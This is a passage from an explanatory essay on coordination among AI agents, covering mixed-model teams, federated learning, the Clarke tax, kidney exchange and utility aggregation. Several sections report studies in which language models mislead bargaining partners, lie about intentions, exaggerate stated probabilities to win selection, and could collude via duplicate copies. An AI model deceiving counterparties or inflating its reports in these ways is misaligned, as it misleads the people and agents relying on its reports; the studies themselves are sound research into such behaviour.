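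Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If two agents each accept both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they must share an error. The check misses cases where both agents accept only the false statement, because these look the same as agreement on the true one.

Mixing works best when the members are about equally accurate. Chen formed all 455 possible teams of three from 15 models. On the harder questions, a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the team's best member, because weaker models outvoted it. But Chen's combinations of three different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) describes a method for selecting teams by both accuracy and uncorrelated errors. With 11 small models, its teams were right 75.5%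 of the time, compared with 74.7% for teams selected for accuracy alone.

Differences between agents can also disappear once they talk. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11 optimisation problems, using a program to score each solution. Each model had the best score on at least one problem. Teams of different models did worse when they debated by reading one another's complete solutions than when they worked separately and submitted the best result. Teams of copies of one model gained slightly from debate. The mixed teams' solutions became more alike after one round. Criticism helped when a fault was easy to find and repair. In a packing problem with a weight limit, debating mixed teams found a valid solution in all 10 runs, and debating copies in 2. In a problem where the fault was hard to locate, mixed teams succeeded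 in none of 10 runs and copies in 6. The measured advantage of diversity came mostly from one problem, on which GPT-4o gave the same good answer every time.

Debate can reduce a mixed team's accuracy much more when the models are small. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a team of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B solved 58.8% of a set of arithmetic problems after debating, while a team of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and five of Llama-3.1-8B solved 33.7%. But in *AgentFugue* (2026), models of different strengths shared intermediate notes on long research tasks, and every model improved, the weaker ones most. Such notes give an agent's partners new information without committing them to its answer. HiddenBench teams likewise did best when they forwarded only facts.

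### The cost of solving a puzzle in two halves

Agents with different representations can each understand their own facts and still fail to put them together. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss in 11 models from seven developers, using 32 types of puzzle meant to be easy for one model. A single model first received the whole puzzle and had one chance to revise its answer. Two copies of the model then each received a partial view, such as two maps of the same maze with different squares blanked out, and could exchange messages for up to 50 rounds. Each answer received a score from 0 to 1, and the collaboration tax is the single model's average score minus the pair's.

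The pairs scored about 28% lower than the single model on average, and the weakest models' scores fell by about half. All 11 models lost most on spatial puzzles such as mazes, less on relational ones such as family trees, and least on constraint puzzles such as timetables and seating plans. One wrong step in a path makes the rest of it wrong, while a wrong answer about one family relation doesn't affect the others. Spatial puzzles also depend more on conventions. Two agents can number the same map square differently if they start counting from different places or put different axes first, but they can identify a guest in a seating plan by name. On constraint puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher in pairs than alone.

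The copies had the same training, so different training cannot explain these losses. A single agent could merge the two views with little loss, keeping 93% to 99% of its score when it received both unmerged. Between 80% and 86% of the total loss arose only when two agents had to merge the views through conversation.

Sun and colleagues identified four stages at which the conversations failed.

| Stage | What successful pairs usually do | Example of a failure |
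|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Take every claim from one of the two views | An agent swapped rows and columns, listed walls that did not exist, and its partner never challenged them |
| Querying | Ask the partner for a specific fact | Two agents took turns announcing clues, never asked for one, and got 1 of 12 entries right |
| Integration | Write out the combined picture before proposing an answer | Two agents agreed on one step into a maze and stopped |
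| Re-derivation | Have the partner work through the answer again | An agent's route crossed a square that its own map marked as a wall, and it ended the conversation before its partner could check |

About two thirds of the failed conversations went wrong at more than one stage. Sun and colleagues then added an instruction for each stage to the agents' prompt. The agents had to cite the source of every claim, ask a specific question in their second message, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute the partner's result before finishing. The instructions recovered about 38% of the loss overall, with a margin of error of 14 points. They recovered 53% on constraint puzzles and 27% on spatial ones. Without the instruction to recompute, the figure fell to 10%. The gain may be smaller than 38% suggests, because in a separate comparison across 31 of the puzzles the average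 score rose only from 0.402 to 0.439. The agents used fewer turns with the instructions, though they wrote more in total.

### Mixed pairs and mixed teams

Sun and colleagues also paired the weak model GPT-4.1-nano with three stronger ones.

| Strong model | Strong model with its copy | GPT-4.1-nano with its copy | Midpoint | Mixed pair, strong model first | Mixed pair, weak model first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
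| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

(The paper's appendix instead defines the figures for single models as scores with the whole puzzle. The low score of 0.35 fits the pairs of copies better, since the puzzles were supposed to be easy for one model.)

Every mixed pair scored above the midpoint but below the strong model paired with a copy of itself. A strong partner can make up for much of a weak one's carelessness, presumably by asking the questions and checking the answer itself. Sun and colleagues did not pair two strong models with different training, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of different training from the effect of having a weaker partner.

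Mixed teams did worse at coordination in ALEM, a simulated survival world that Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*. Three agents explore, gather materials, craft tools and fight. Some tasks require several agents to act on the same target at the same moment, or one agent to finish what another has begun. ALEM scores these coordination tasks separately from the base tasks. Tessera and colleagues tested six teams of three different models and compared each with the average score of its three models when each worked only with copies of itself. All six mixed teams scored lower on coordination, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, or about a third of the score of the teams of copies. On base tasks, the mixed teams scored 1.1 points higher on average.

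Coordination scores also depended on which model did which job. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models scored 5.0% with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% with Gemini as the miner. The same models averaged 11.9% in teams made up of copies of a single model.

Tessera and colleagues suggest that different models may have to align their ways of communicating and planning. Unequal skill alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose one model does its part of a task with probability $p$ and another with probability $q$, independently. If both parts are necessary, two copies of the same model succeed with probability $p^2$ or $q^2$, and a mixed pair succeeds with probability $pq$, which is below the average of the two by $(p-q)^2/2$. If one success is enough, the mixed pair is above the average by the same amount. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.3$, the mixed pair scores 0.27 instead of 0.45 when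 both must succeed, and 0.93 instead of 0.75 when one is enough. In ALEM, an achievement counts as soon as any agent unlocks it, so we should expect mixed teams to gain on base tasks and lose on tasks that need several agents. In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, one careful agent can do much of the work for both, which fits the finding that mixed pairs score above the midpoint.

There is some evidence that conventions matter as well. A team of three Gemma models lost 1.3 points on coordination, while a team of GPT-5.4, Gemma and Qwen models lost 3.0, even though its members' individual coordination scores were closer together. But with only 10 to 20 runs per team, this difference could be due to chance.

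### Why agents should not average their recommendations

Agents that cannot agree on an action might average their recommendations. Suppose two agents have to choose a number $x$, and their utilities on a common scale are $-x^2/2$ for agent 1 and $-9(x-1)^2/2$ for agent 2. Agent 1 recommends 0 and agent 2 recommends 1.

| Choice | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (agent 1's recommendation) | 0 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
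| 0.5 (the average) | −0.125 | −1.125 | −1.25 |
| 0.9 (the best joint choice) | −0.405 | −0.045 | −0.45 |
| 1 (agent 2's recommendation) | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The average is much worse than simply following agent 2. A recommendation tells the other agent where a utility function peaks, but not how steeply it falls away from the peak. Agent 2's utility falls nine times as fast, so the best choice gives its recommendation nine times the weight. For utilities of the form $-h_i(x-x_i)^2/2$, the total is highest at

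$$x^* = \frac{\sum_i h_i x_i}{\sum_i h_i}.$$

Each agent therefore has to send two numbers, its recommendation $x_i$ and the curvature $h_i$ of its utility. These numbers are not enough when utilities have more than one peak. If one agent recommends passing a rock on the left and another recommends passing it on the right, an average of the two can steer closer to the rock than either recommendation does.

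### Federated learning on unlike data

Federated learning trains one model on data that stay with their owners, such as the records of several hospitals. In the standard method, federated averaging, a server sends the current model to every participant. Each participant trains it for several steps on its own data and sends back the resulting parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The server averages these parameters and starts the next round.

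If the participants' data are unlike, their models move towards different solutions, and the average can settle away from the best joint model. Researchers call this client drift. The two agents above can serve as an example, with $x$ as the only parameter and each utility function as the fit to one participant's data. If each step moves $x$ by a tenth of the slope, federated averaging settles at these values:

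| Local steps per round | Final value of $x$ | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.45 |
| 5 | 0.71 | −0.63 |
| 10 | 0.61 | −0.88 |
| Until each participant reaches its own optimum | 0.50 | −1.25 |

At 0.9 the two participants pull equally hard in opposite directions. Participant 2 soon reaches its own optimum at 1 and stops, while participant 1 continues towards 0. This drift occurs even without noise and with everyone taking part, consistent with an earlier proof cited in *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange* (2026). Taking one step per round avoids the drift, but the participants must then send the whole model after every step.

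Several methods allow more local steps with less drift. FedProx adds a penalty for moving away from the shared model. In the example, if participants fully minimise their penalised objectives, a penalty of $9(x - x_{\text{shared}})^2/2$ moves the final value from 0.5 to 0.83. A stronger penalty brings it closer to 0.9 but slows training. According to *Joint Domain-Class Modeling for Federated Learning Under Feature Skew* (2026), SCAFFOLD estimates each participant's drift and corrects its steps. At 0.9, the correction replaces each participant's own pull with the average pull, which is zero, so both stay there.

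Other methods change the averaging itself. *FedPM* (2025) replaces the plain average with one that takes curvature into account, which in the example would give participant 2 nine times the weight. For a large model, curvature takes a lot of computation to calculate and a lot of data to send. HWA, a method described in *Accelerated Training of Federated Learning via Second-Order Methods* (2025), uses curvature only for the output layer, with one number per parameter.

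Models may also store the same knowledge in different places. Suppose one network uses its first internal unit for the size of a house and its second for the location, and another network does the reverse. The two can make identical predictions, but averaging their parameters gives two units that each mix size and location, and the averaged network can no longer separate them. Distillation avoids this by training the shared model to reproduce the participants' predictions, which have the same meaning in every network.

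Another solution is to keep the representation fixed during training. *OvA-LP* (Park, Yeo and Lee, 2025) freezes a pretrained image model and lets the participants train only a simple classifier on top of it, with a separate yes-or-no decision for each category. In a test with 100 participants whose images came from very different categories, the method kept 95.9% of the accuracy it reached when everyone had similar data, while two other recent methods kept 10.1% and 34.5%. It relies on a pretrained model that already distinguishes the things the participants care about.

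All these corrections assume that participants report honestly. If participant 2 reported a curvature of 90 instead of 9, the weighted average would move from 0.9 to 0.99, closer to participant 2's own optimum and further from the best joint choice.

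## The Clarke tax and truthful reporting by agents with their own goals

Like participants in federated learning, agents with separate owners may gain by misreporting whenever a joint decision depends on their reports. The convoy's first owner values the bridge at 10 and the tunnel at 8, while the second values the bridge at 3 and the tunnel at 6, so the tunnel has the higher total, 14 to 13. If the first owner's agent reports 12 for the bridge instead of 10, the bridge is chosen by 15 to 14 and the first owner gains 2.

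A mechanism is a rule that turns agents' reports into a joint decision and sometimes payments. It is truthful if no agent can gain by misreporting. The economist Edward Clarke published a truthful mechanism in 1971. *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents* (Ephrati and Rosenschein, 1991) proposed using it instead of negotiation between programs with different goals.

### How the tax works

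Each agent reports how much it values each possible future state of the world, and the group chooses the state with the highest total value. Each agent pays a tax equal to the loss its participation causes the others. This loss is the highest total the others could have had without the agent, minus the total they get now, both calculated from the others' reports. An agent whose report did not change the outcome pays nothing.

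In the convoy, if both agents are honest, the second owner pays 2, because without the second owner the convoy would have taken the bridge and the first owner would have had 10 instead of 8. The first owner pays nothing. If the first owner's agent reports 12 for the bridge, the convoy takes the bridge, but the first owner owes 3 because the second owner gets 3 instead of 6. The first owner ends up with 10 − 3 = 7, which is less than the 8 it gets if its agent is honest.

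The general proof is short. Let $v_i(k)$ be what state $k$ is really worth to agent $i$, and let $w_j(k)$ be what agent $j$ reports. If the group chooses state $k^*$, agent $i$'s payoff after tax is

$$v_i(k^*) + \sum_{j\neq i} w_j(k^*) - \max_k \sum_{j\neq i} w_j(k).$$

Agent $i$ cannot affect the last term, which depends only on the others' reports, so it wants the group to choose the state that maximises the sum of the first two. The mechanism maximises agent $i$'s reported worth plus the others' reported worth, which is the same sum if agent $i$ truthfully reports $v_i$. No other report can give agent $i$ a better result, whatever the other agents report, even if they lie. Economists call such a strategy dominant and call mechanisms of this type Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms.

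### Three agents and a table of blocks

Ephrati and Rosenschein illustrate the tax with three agents that want to arrange the same coloured blocks in different ways. Each move costs 1. From the starting position, agents 1, 2 and 3 would need 2, 3 and 4 moves to reach their own goals. Each agent values a state by the number of moves it would save by starting from there, so a state further from its goal than the starting position has negative worth. The table shows the first four of the six candidate states, including the winner.

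| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Total without agent 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total without agent 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Total without agent 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

State 3 wins with a total of 6. It is one move short of satisfying each of the three agents' goals. Nobody pays a tax, because state 3 would still tie for first place if any one agent were absent.

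The result depends on how the agents calculate a state's value. If they gave full value to states that satisfy their whole goal and zero to all others, state 4 would win because it satisfies agent 3's goal, which is worth 4. Agent 3 would pay 3, the value of agent 2's goal. The group would then save five moves instead of six, even though every agent reported its valuation honestly.

Ephrati and Rosenschein show that agents regain an incentive to lie if they skip the vote and let a program compute the best compromise from their stated goals. In their example, if agent 1 adds two conditions to its stated goal, the program chooses state 1, which gives agent 1 a value of 2 instead of the 1 it would get by reporting truthfully.

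### Why the tax must leave the group

Suppose the agents split the tax equally among themselves. Agent 1 could then report 5, 0, −2 and 0 for the first four states instead of 2, 0, 1 and 0. States 2 and 4 would tie with totals of 5, and in Ephrati and Rosenschein's example the group chooses state 2. Agents 2 and 3 each pay 2. Agent 1 gets a state worth 0 to it instead of one worth 1, but its share of the tax is 4/3, so it comes out ahead by 1/3. The proof no longer applies because agent 1's payoff now includes a share of the others' taxes, which its own report can increase.

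If the tax leaves the group, telling the truth is still the best strategy, but the group loses the money. In the convoy, the two owners get 14 from the tunnel and pay 2 in tax, which leaves them with 12. Taking the bridge without a vote would have given them 13. Ephrati and Rosenschein note that the outcome is not Pareto optimal, because a taxpayer could keep its money without making any other member worse off.

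They suggest dividing the agents into separate voting groups according to whose goals or plans conflict. Each group would pay its taxes to agents in other groups. They expect the total tax to fall as groups grow, because one agent in a large group seldom changes the outcome.

Dividing up the work raises a similar problem. Agents have a reason to understate how much they value the chosen state if those that value it most must do most of the work, even though that division seems fair. The agents must therefore fix their shares of the work before they vote. Basing the shares on the goals they declared earlier does not solve the problem, because an agent could declare a false goal to reduce its share.

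### Currency, collusion, privacy and computation

An agent's payoff is the worth of a state minus a tax, so both must be in the same unit, and an extra unit must matter equally to the agent in every state. Whether one unit of money means the same to different agents is a separate question. Ephrati and Rosenschein suggest that agents without a common currency could pay by working towards one another's goals later, but they wonder whether an agent could avoid paying by continually joining new voting groups. Somebody would also have to record the debts.

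The proof covers one agent that misreports alone, but two agents can cheat together. Suppose two agents each prefer the tunnel to the bridge by 2, and a third prefers the bridge by 10. If all are honest, the bridge wins. If the first two both claim to prefer the tunnel by 20, the tunnel wins by 40 to 10. Neither pays any tax, because the tunnel would still have won by 20 to 10 if only one of them had taken part. They gain 2 each and the third agent loses 10. Ephrati and Rosenschein left this problem unsolved. It seems particularly serious for AI agents, because an owner that can run two copies of an agent under different names could do the same alone.

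The agents also have to reveal all their preferences to whoever counts the votes. A follow-up paper, *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents* (1993), presents voting schemes that distribute the counting, so that fewer agents learn how any one agent voted. It also considers how to give some agents more influence than others. Ephrati and Rosenschein (1996), in *Deriving consensus in multiagent systems*, consider procedures in which agents don't have to reveal all their preferences or list all the alternatives before voting.

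Choosing by this method takes a lot of computation when there are many alternatives. If each of ten tasks in a plan could go to any of three agents, a vote on who does what has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ alternatives for that plan alone. To calculate the taxes, the group must also find the best state again with each agent left out, so ten agents solve up to eleven problems.

Agents may gain by lying if the mechanism only approximates the best choice. Suppose a program saves time by examining only the options that at least one agent rates above 10. If no agent rates the best overall option that highly, an agent can gain by exaggerating how much it values that option so that the program examines it.

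### Choices without payments

Without payments, agents usually cannot guarantee truthful reports. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 studied rules that can select any of three or more alternatives, which agents may rank in any order. Both proved that such a rule prevents agents from gaining by misreporting only if it always selects one particular agent's favorite alternative.

For example, five agents vote on a route, with ties going to the bridge. Two want the bridge and two want the tunnel. The fifth wants the detour and prefers the tunnel to the bridge. If it votes honestly, the bridge wins the tie, but if it votes for the tunnel, the tunnel wins by three votes to two. With only two routes, no agent could gain by voting dishonestly under majority voting.

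The Clarke tax avoids this result because its agents' preferences are not arbitrary, as they all prefer to pay less tax. Other restrictions on preferences can also make truthful rules possible, as in student-proposing deferred acceptance, a procedure for assigning students to schools. Each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants, and those it rejects apply to their next choice. Students care only about their own place, and none can gain by submitting a false ranking.

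### When one agent's facts change another agent's payoff

The Clarke tax requires each agent to know what every state is worth to it, but agents that need to pool information often do not know this. If only agent 2 knows whether the tunnel is open, agent 1 cannot say what the tunnel is worth to agent 1's owner. Economists call values interdependent when they depend in this way on what other agents know.

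Suppose two owners must adopt the same software tool, A or B. Agent 1 has tested both tools and knows their quality, while agent 2 knows nothing about them. The first owner's gain equals the quality of the tool they adopt. The second owner gains as much as the first from tool A but cannot use tool B. To make agent 1 take the second owner into account, the group could pay it a bonus of 3 whenever they adopt tool A.

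| Quality of A | Quality of B | Best for both owners | Best for agent 1, no bonus | Best for agent 1, bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | A (8 against 6) | B (6 against 4) | A (7 against 6) |
| 1 | 3 | B (3 against 2) | B (3 against 1) | A (4 against 3) |

The bonus corrects the decision in one case but makes it wrong in the other. It would have to equal tool A's quality to be right in every case, and only agent 1 knows that quality. Making the bonus depend on agent 1's report does not help, because agent 1 would always report whatever earns the largest bonus for the tool it wants.

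Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, proved that this problem is general. In their main theorem, each agent knows one number about each option, and that number may affect everyone's payoff from the option. Let $a_{kj}$ be the strength with which a given agent $i$'s number for option $k$ affects agent $j$. A mechanism that always chooses the highest total can be truthful for agent $i$ only if

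$$\frac{a_{ki}}{a_{li}} = \frac{\sum_j a_{kj}}{\sum_j a_{lj}}$$

for every two options $k$ and $l$ that might both be chosen. In other words, the agent's facts must affect its own payoffs in the same proportion as they affect the total. In the example with the two tools, the ratio is 1 for agent 1 but 2 for the total. The condition holds if each agent's facts matter only to itself, as Clarke assumed, or if they affect everyone equally. Otherwise it holds only by coincidence.

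The theorem assumes that the agents' facts are statistically independent, that utilities are linear in money, and that payments depend only on reports. Jehiel and Moldovanu use a weaker standard of truthfulness than Clarke, since honesty only has to be an agent's best strategy when the others are honest too. They also do not require the payments to balance or the agents to take part voluntarily, so even unlimited outside subsidies would not solve the problem.

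The result is more favourable if each agent's private information is a single number. Suppose everyone knows that tool B has a quality of 6. Tool A is better for the two owners together if its quality is above 3. With a bonus of 3, agent 1 prefers tool A in exactly those cases. Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that a suitable mechanism exists whenever the options rank in the same order by how strongly the number affects the agent and by how strongly it affects the group. But an agent that has read a long contract knows much more than one number, so the impossibility result seems to fit most AI agents better.

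The independence assumption fits AI agents less well, because agents that have read overlapping documents could check one another's reports. Jehiel and Moldovanu consider it their most restrictive assumption and suspect that better results are possible without it. However, known mechanisms that exploit correlated information may need enormous payments if the correlation is weak. In *Informational size and two-stage mechanisms*, McLean and Postlewaite study the case where each agent knows little that the others don't. Their mechanism first elicits the facts that matter to several agents and announces them to everyone. Each agent then knows what the options are worth to it, so the group can use a VCG mechanism.

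*Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) avoids the impossibility result by delaying the payments. The agents report their facts, the group chooses an option, and each agent observes its own payoff. The agents then report these payoffs, and the final payments depend on these second reports. In the example with the tools, the group could pay agent 1 the amount agent 2 reports having gained. Agent 1 would then receive twice the quality of tool A if the group chose A, or the quality of tool B if it chose B, so it would want the tool that is best for both owners.

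This works only if agent 2 reports its gain honestly, and it has no particular reason to, because its own payment does not depend on that report. A small bribe from agent 1 would be enough to make it exaggerate. *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations* changes the rules so that an honest second report is strictly better for the agent. But the solution is then no longer subgame perfect, so some of the strategies it relies on might not be in an agent's interest when the time comes to follow them. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, give an example with one buyer and one seller in which Mezzetti's type of mechanism is truthful and chooses the best outcome but cannot guarantee that both want to take part. The agents must also be able to measure the results and still be around to pay. A group choosing a software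 tool could meet these requirements more easily than one planning for the next thirty years.

### Kidney exchange

Kidney exchange already uses an optimiser that relies on data from organisations with their own interests. A patient may have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible. Two such pairs can swap donors, and a donor without a paired patient can start a chain of transplants. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reported that about 800 US patients a year received kidneys through exchanges. Three large national platforms arranged exchanges across hospitals, and hospitals also arranged their own.

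A hospital can sometimes help its own patients by hiding them from a platform. Suppose it has two pairs that could swap with each other, and one of them could instead join a three-way exchange with two pairs from elsewhere. The platform would choose the three-way exchange, which produces three transplants but only one for the hospital's patients. If the hospital withholds both pairs and arranges the swap itself, its patients get two transplants, but the total falls from three to two.

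Hospitals have withheld easily matched pairs like these and left the platforms with harder ones. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues found in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (2019) that hospitals arranged most exchange transplants themselves. They estimated that fixing the market's failures could increase transplants by 30 to 63 percent, or roughly 240 to 500 more a year from a base of 800. Strategic withholding accounts for only part of this loss, because hospitals also consider only some of the benefits to their patients when deciding whether to use a platform.

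Agarwal and colleagues also found that the platforms did not reward hospitals in the best way for submitting patients and donors. A pair that is easy to match makes more transplants possible for others, so rewarding hospitals for that contribution would apply the logic of the Clarke tax in reverse. According to *Kidney exchange needs to be conducted at scale, in Vox* (2018), the researchers suggested that encouraging full participation might require redesigning the platforms and reforming hospital reimbursement.

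### What language models report when their goals differ

Hospitals withhold information because they gain from it, but language models mislead each other in bargaining even when it brings them no advantage. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents bargain over groceries. Each agent had a private limit, the highest price it would pay or the lowest it would accept, and in some trials only one side knew both limits. A language model rated the honesty of the better-informed side from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against its own interest). All five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means "misleading but technically true". In one trial, a seller whose limit was $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price.

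The better-informed side nevertheless got the worse deal. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer took between 58% and 70% of the gains from trade. The uninformed agents opened with tougher offers, and the informed ones conceded more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained the small model Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit, which made it bargain better but less honestly. When they trained buyer and seller together, the agents' total gains fell below the untrained model's.

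Changing an agent's goal can also make it share less of what it knows. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, used the game Werewolf, in which a village tries to identify hidden enemies. One villager, the Seer, can secretly learn other players' roles. When the Seer's goal was to help the village, 53% of its statements revealed its role or what it had learned. When its only goal was to survive, the share fell to 37%. Across the village roles, having one player with this selfish goal lowered the village's win rate by about 14 percentage points on average, although few of the individual comparisons were statistically significant. The selfish players did not survive significantly more often.

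Even without payments, groups can discourage lying by remembering who lied. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents sharing a resource announced what they intended to do. Some lied without being told to, and more lied when the rules explicitly allowed it. Lies became less effective when agents could see one another's past actions.

### Whether payment rules make language models truthful

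In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested payment rules. Six agents, using two small Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each proposed material for a web search and stated the probability that it was relevant. A coordinator selected the two agents with the highest probabilities. Zhou and colleagues measured each agent's honest belief by the probability it gave before anything depended on its answer. When selection brought a reward, the agents raised their reports by 0.218 on average compared with a neutral request, and 95.8% of the eligible agents exaggerated enough to cross the cutoff for selection.

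A natural remedy is to reward accuracy with the Brier score, which gives an agent $1-(r-y)^2$, where $r$ is the reported probability and $y$ is 1 if the material turns out to be relevant and 0 if not. Exaggerating by $d$ lowers the score by $d^2$ on average, so an agent that cares only about the score does best by reporting honestly. But if being selected is worth $b$ to the agent and the score has weight $\eta$, the agent gains from an exaggeration that gets it selected whenever $b > \eta d^2$. With $b = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, an agent can gain by exaggerating by up to 0.31. In the experiment, the score reduced the average inflation to 0.070, but 51.6% of the eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

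Two other rules subtract the value of being selected from a selected agent's pay, so it gains nothing from selection. One of them also pays agents for relevant material and charges them a Clarke tax for displacing others. Zhou and colleagues tested these rules with a tool that showed each agent the expected payoff of every possible report but left the choice of report to the model.

| Payment rule | Average distance from honest belief | Agents crossing the cutoff | Same selection as with honest reports |
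|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Score minus the value of selection | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| The same with a Clarke tax | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Payment rules can therefore make language models report almost truthfully. In this test, subtracting the value of selection produced nearly all of the improvement, and adding the Clarke tax had mixed effects. The tax helped more in simulations where agents slightly miscalculated their payoffs. The share of errors that changed the selection fell from 18.6% to 11.2%, because the tax made agents lose about twice as much payoff from such errors.

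The tool made reports under the plain accuracy score less honest. Their average distance from the honest belief rose from 0.225 without the tool to 0.325 with it. An agent that is better at calculating its own advantage exploits a flawed rule more, so more capable agents may need better rules.

The rules also require the coordinator to know what selection is worth to each agent. In the simulations, a 5% error in this value reduced the share of correct selections from nearly 100% to 46.5% with the Clarke tax and to about 15% without it. If an agent's owner profits from selection in a way the coordinator cannot see, the agent would still have a reason to exaggerate. Zhou and colleagues leave collusion and balancing payments to future work.

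Even a mechanism that makes honesty the best strategy works only if the agents recognise this. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This is the Clarke tax for a single item, since the winner pays what the item was worth to the bidder it displaced. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in such auctions. The item was worth between $0 and $49 to each bidder. The models bid less than the item was worth to them, by an average of $0.50 to $5.30 depending on the model. This was a mistake, because a lower bid doesn't reduce the price the winner pays and can make the bidder lose the item.

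The errors shrank to between $0.10 and $1.20 when the price rose step by step and the agents only had to decide whether to stay in. At each step, an agent can see that staying is safe as long as the price is below its value. Setting out the possible payoffs in the prompt roughly halved the errors. In deferred acceptance, telling the agents that a rejection only moves them on to their next choice reduced the error in their rankings from 4.2% to 0.2%. Prompts that told agents to think about their opponents' beliefs made play worse overall. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models were nearly truthful without such help.

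A group may not notice these mistakes if it looks only at the decisions. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran the same type of auction with two models. The winning bidder bid its exact value in all 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout but in only one of 30 with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The right bidder still won every time because the bidders' values were far apart (for example, 40, 65 and 90). The smaller model's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100, so even the inaccurate ones beat the others. With values of 88 and 90, the same errors could easily have given the item to the wrong bidder.

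Language models also respond to rules that reward lying. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compared several procedures for matching without payments. Under the Boston mechanism, which gives priority to those who rank an option first, agents that misreported their preferences often got a better match. Under a more complicated variant of deferred acceptance, some misreports could in theory have helped the agent, but misreporting often left it worse off.

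*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that VCG mechanisms cannot be relied on with language models, because a model may rank the same options differently under different prompts. It proves that for any payment scheme, some assignment of prompts makes truthful reporting strictly worse than lying. The proof treats the preferences a prompt produces as the agent's own. If the agent instead represents an owner with stable preferences, Clarke's proof still holds for the owner, who does best when the agent reports those preferences accurately. An agent that is easily swayed by its prompt then costs its owner money, just as one that bids too low does.

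## Putting different agents' utilities on one scale

The Clarke tax measures the agents' gains in money and adds them up. Agents without a common currency have only their utility functions, which contain no information about how one agent's gain compares with another's.

### Units and zeros

Suppose two agents have to choose one of three plans.

| | Plan P | Plan Q | Plan R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's utility | 0 | 6 | 10 |
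| Agent 2's utility | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

These numbers describe how each agent chooses among lotteries. Agent 2's utility of 0.8 for Q means that agent 2 is indifferent between Q and a lottery with an 80% chance of P and a 20% chance of R. For agent 1, Q is as good as a 60% chance of R and a 40% chance of P. But 107, 87 and 7 would describe agent 2's choices just as well as 1, 0.8 and 0, because 0.8 × 107 + 0.2 × 7 = 87. If $U$ represents an agent's preferences among lotteries, so does $a + bU$ for any number $a$ and any positive $b$. Changing $a$ moves the zero and changing $b$ changes the unit, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, but neither affects the agent's choices.

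The plan with the highest total can depend on the unit used for each agent's utilities, but not on where the zero is, since adding 7 to all of agent 2's utilities adds 7 to every plan's total.

| Agent 2's utilities multiplied by | Total for P | Total for Q | Total for R | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.8 | 10 | R |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 10 | Q |
| 100 | 100 | 86 | 10 | P |

R wins if the multiplier is below 5, Q if it is between 5 and 30, and P if it is above 30. All three plans are Pareto optimal, so that criterion does not narrow the choice either.

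### Harsanyi's theorem

Why add utilities at all, when a group could also multiply them or look only at the worst-off agent? According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, earlier utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick took the adding for granted. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived it from three assumptions:

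1. Each agent maximises expected utility.
2. The group's preferences also maximise the expected value of some utility function $W$, with the same probabilities.
3. If every agent is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If one lottery is better for some agent and worse for none, the group prefers it.

$W$ is therefore a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, with positive weights, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

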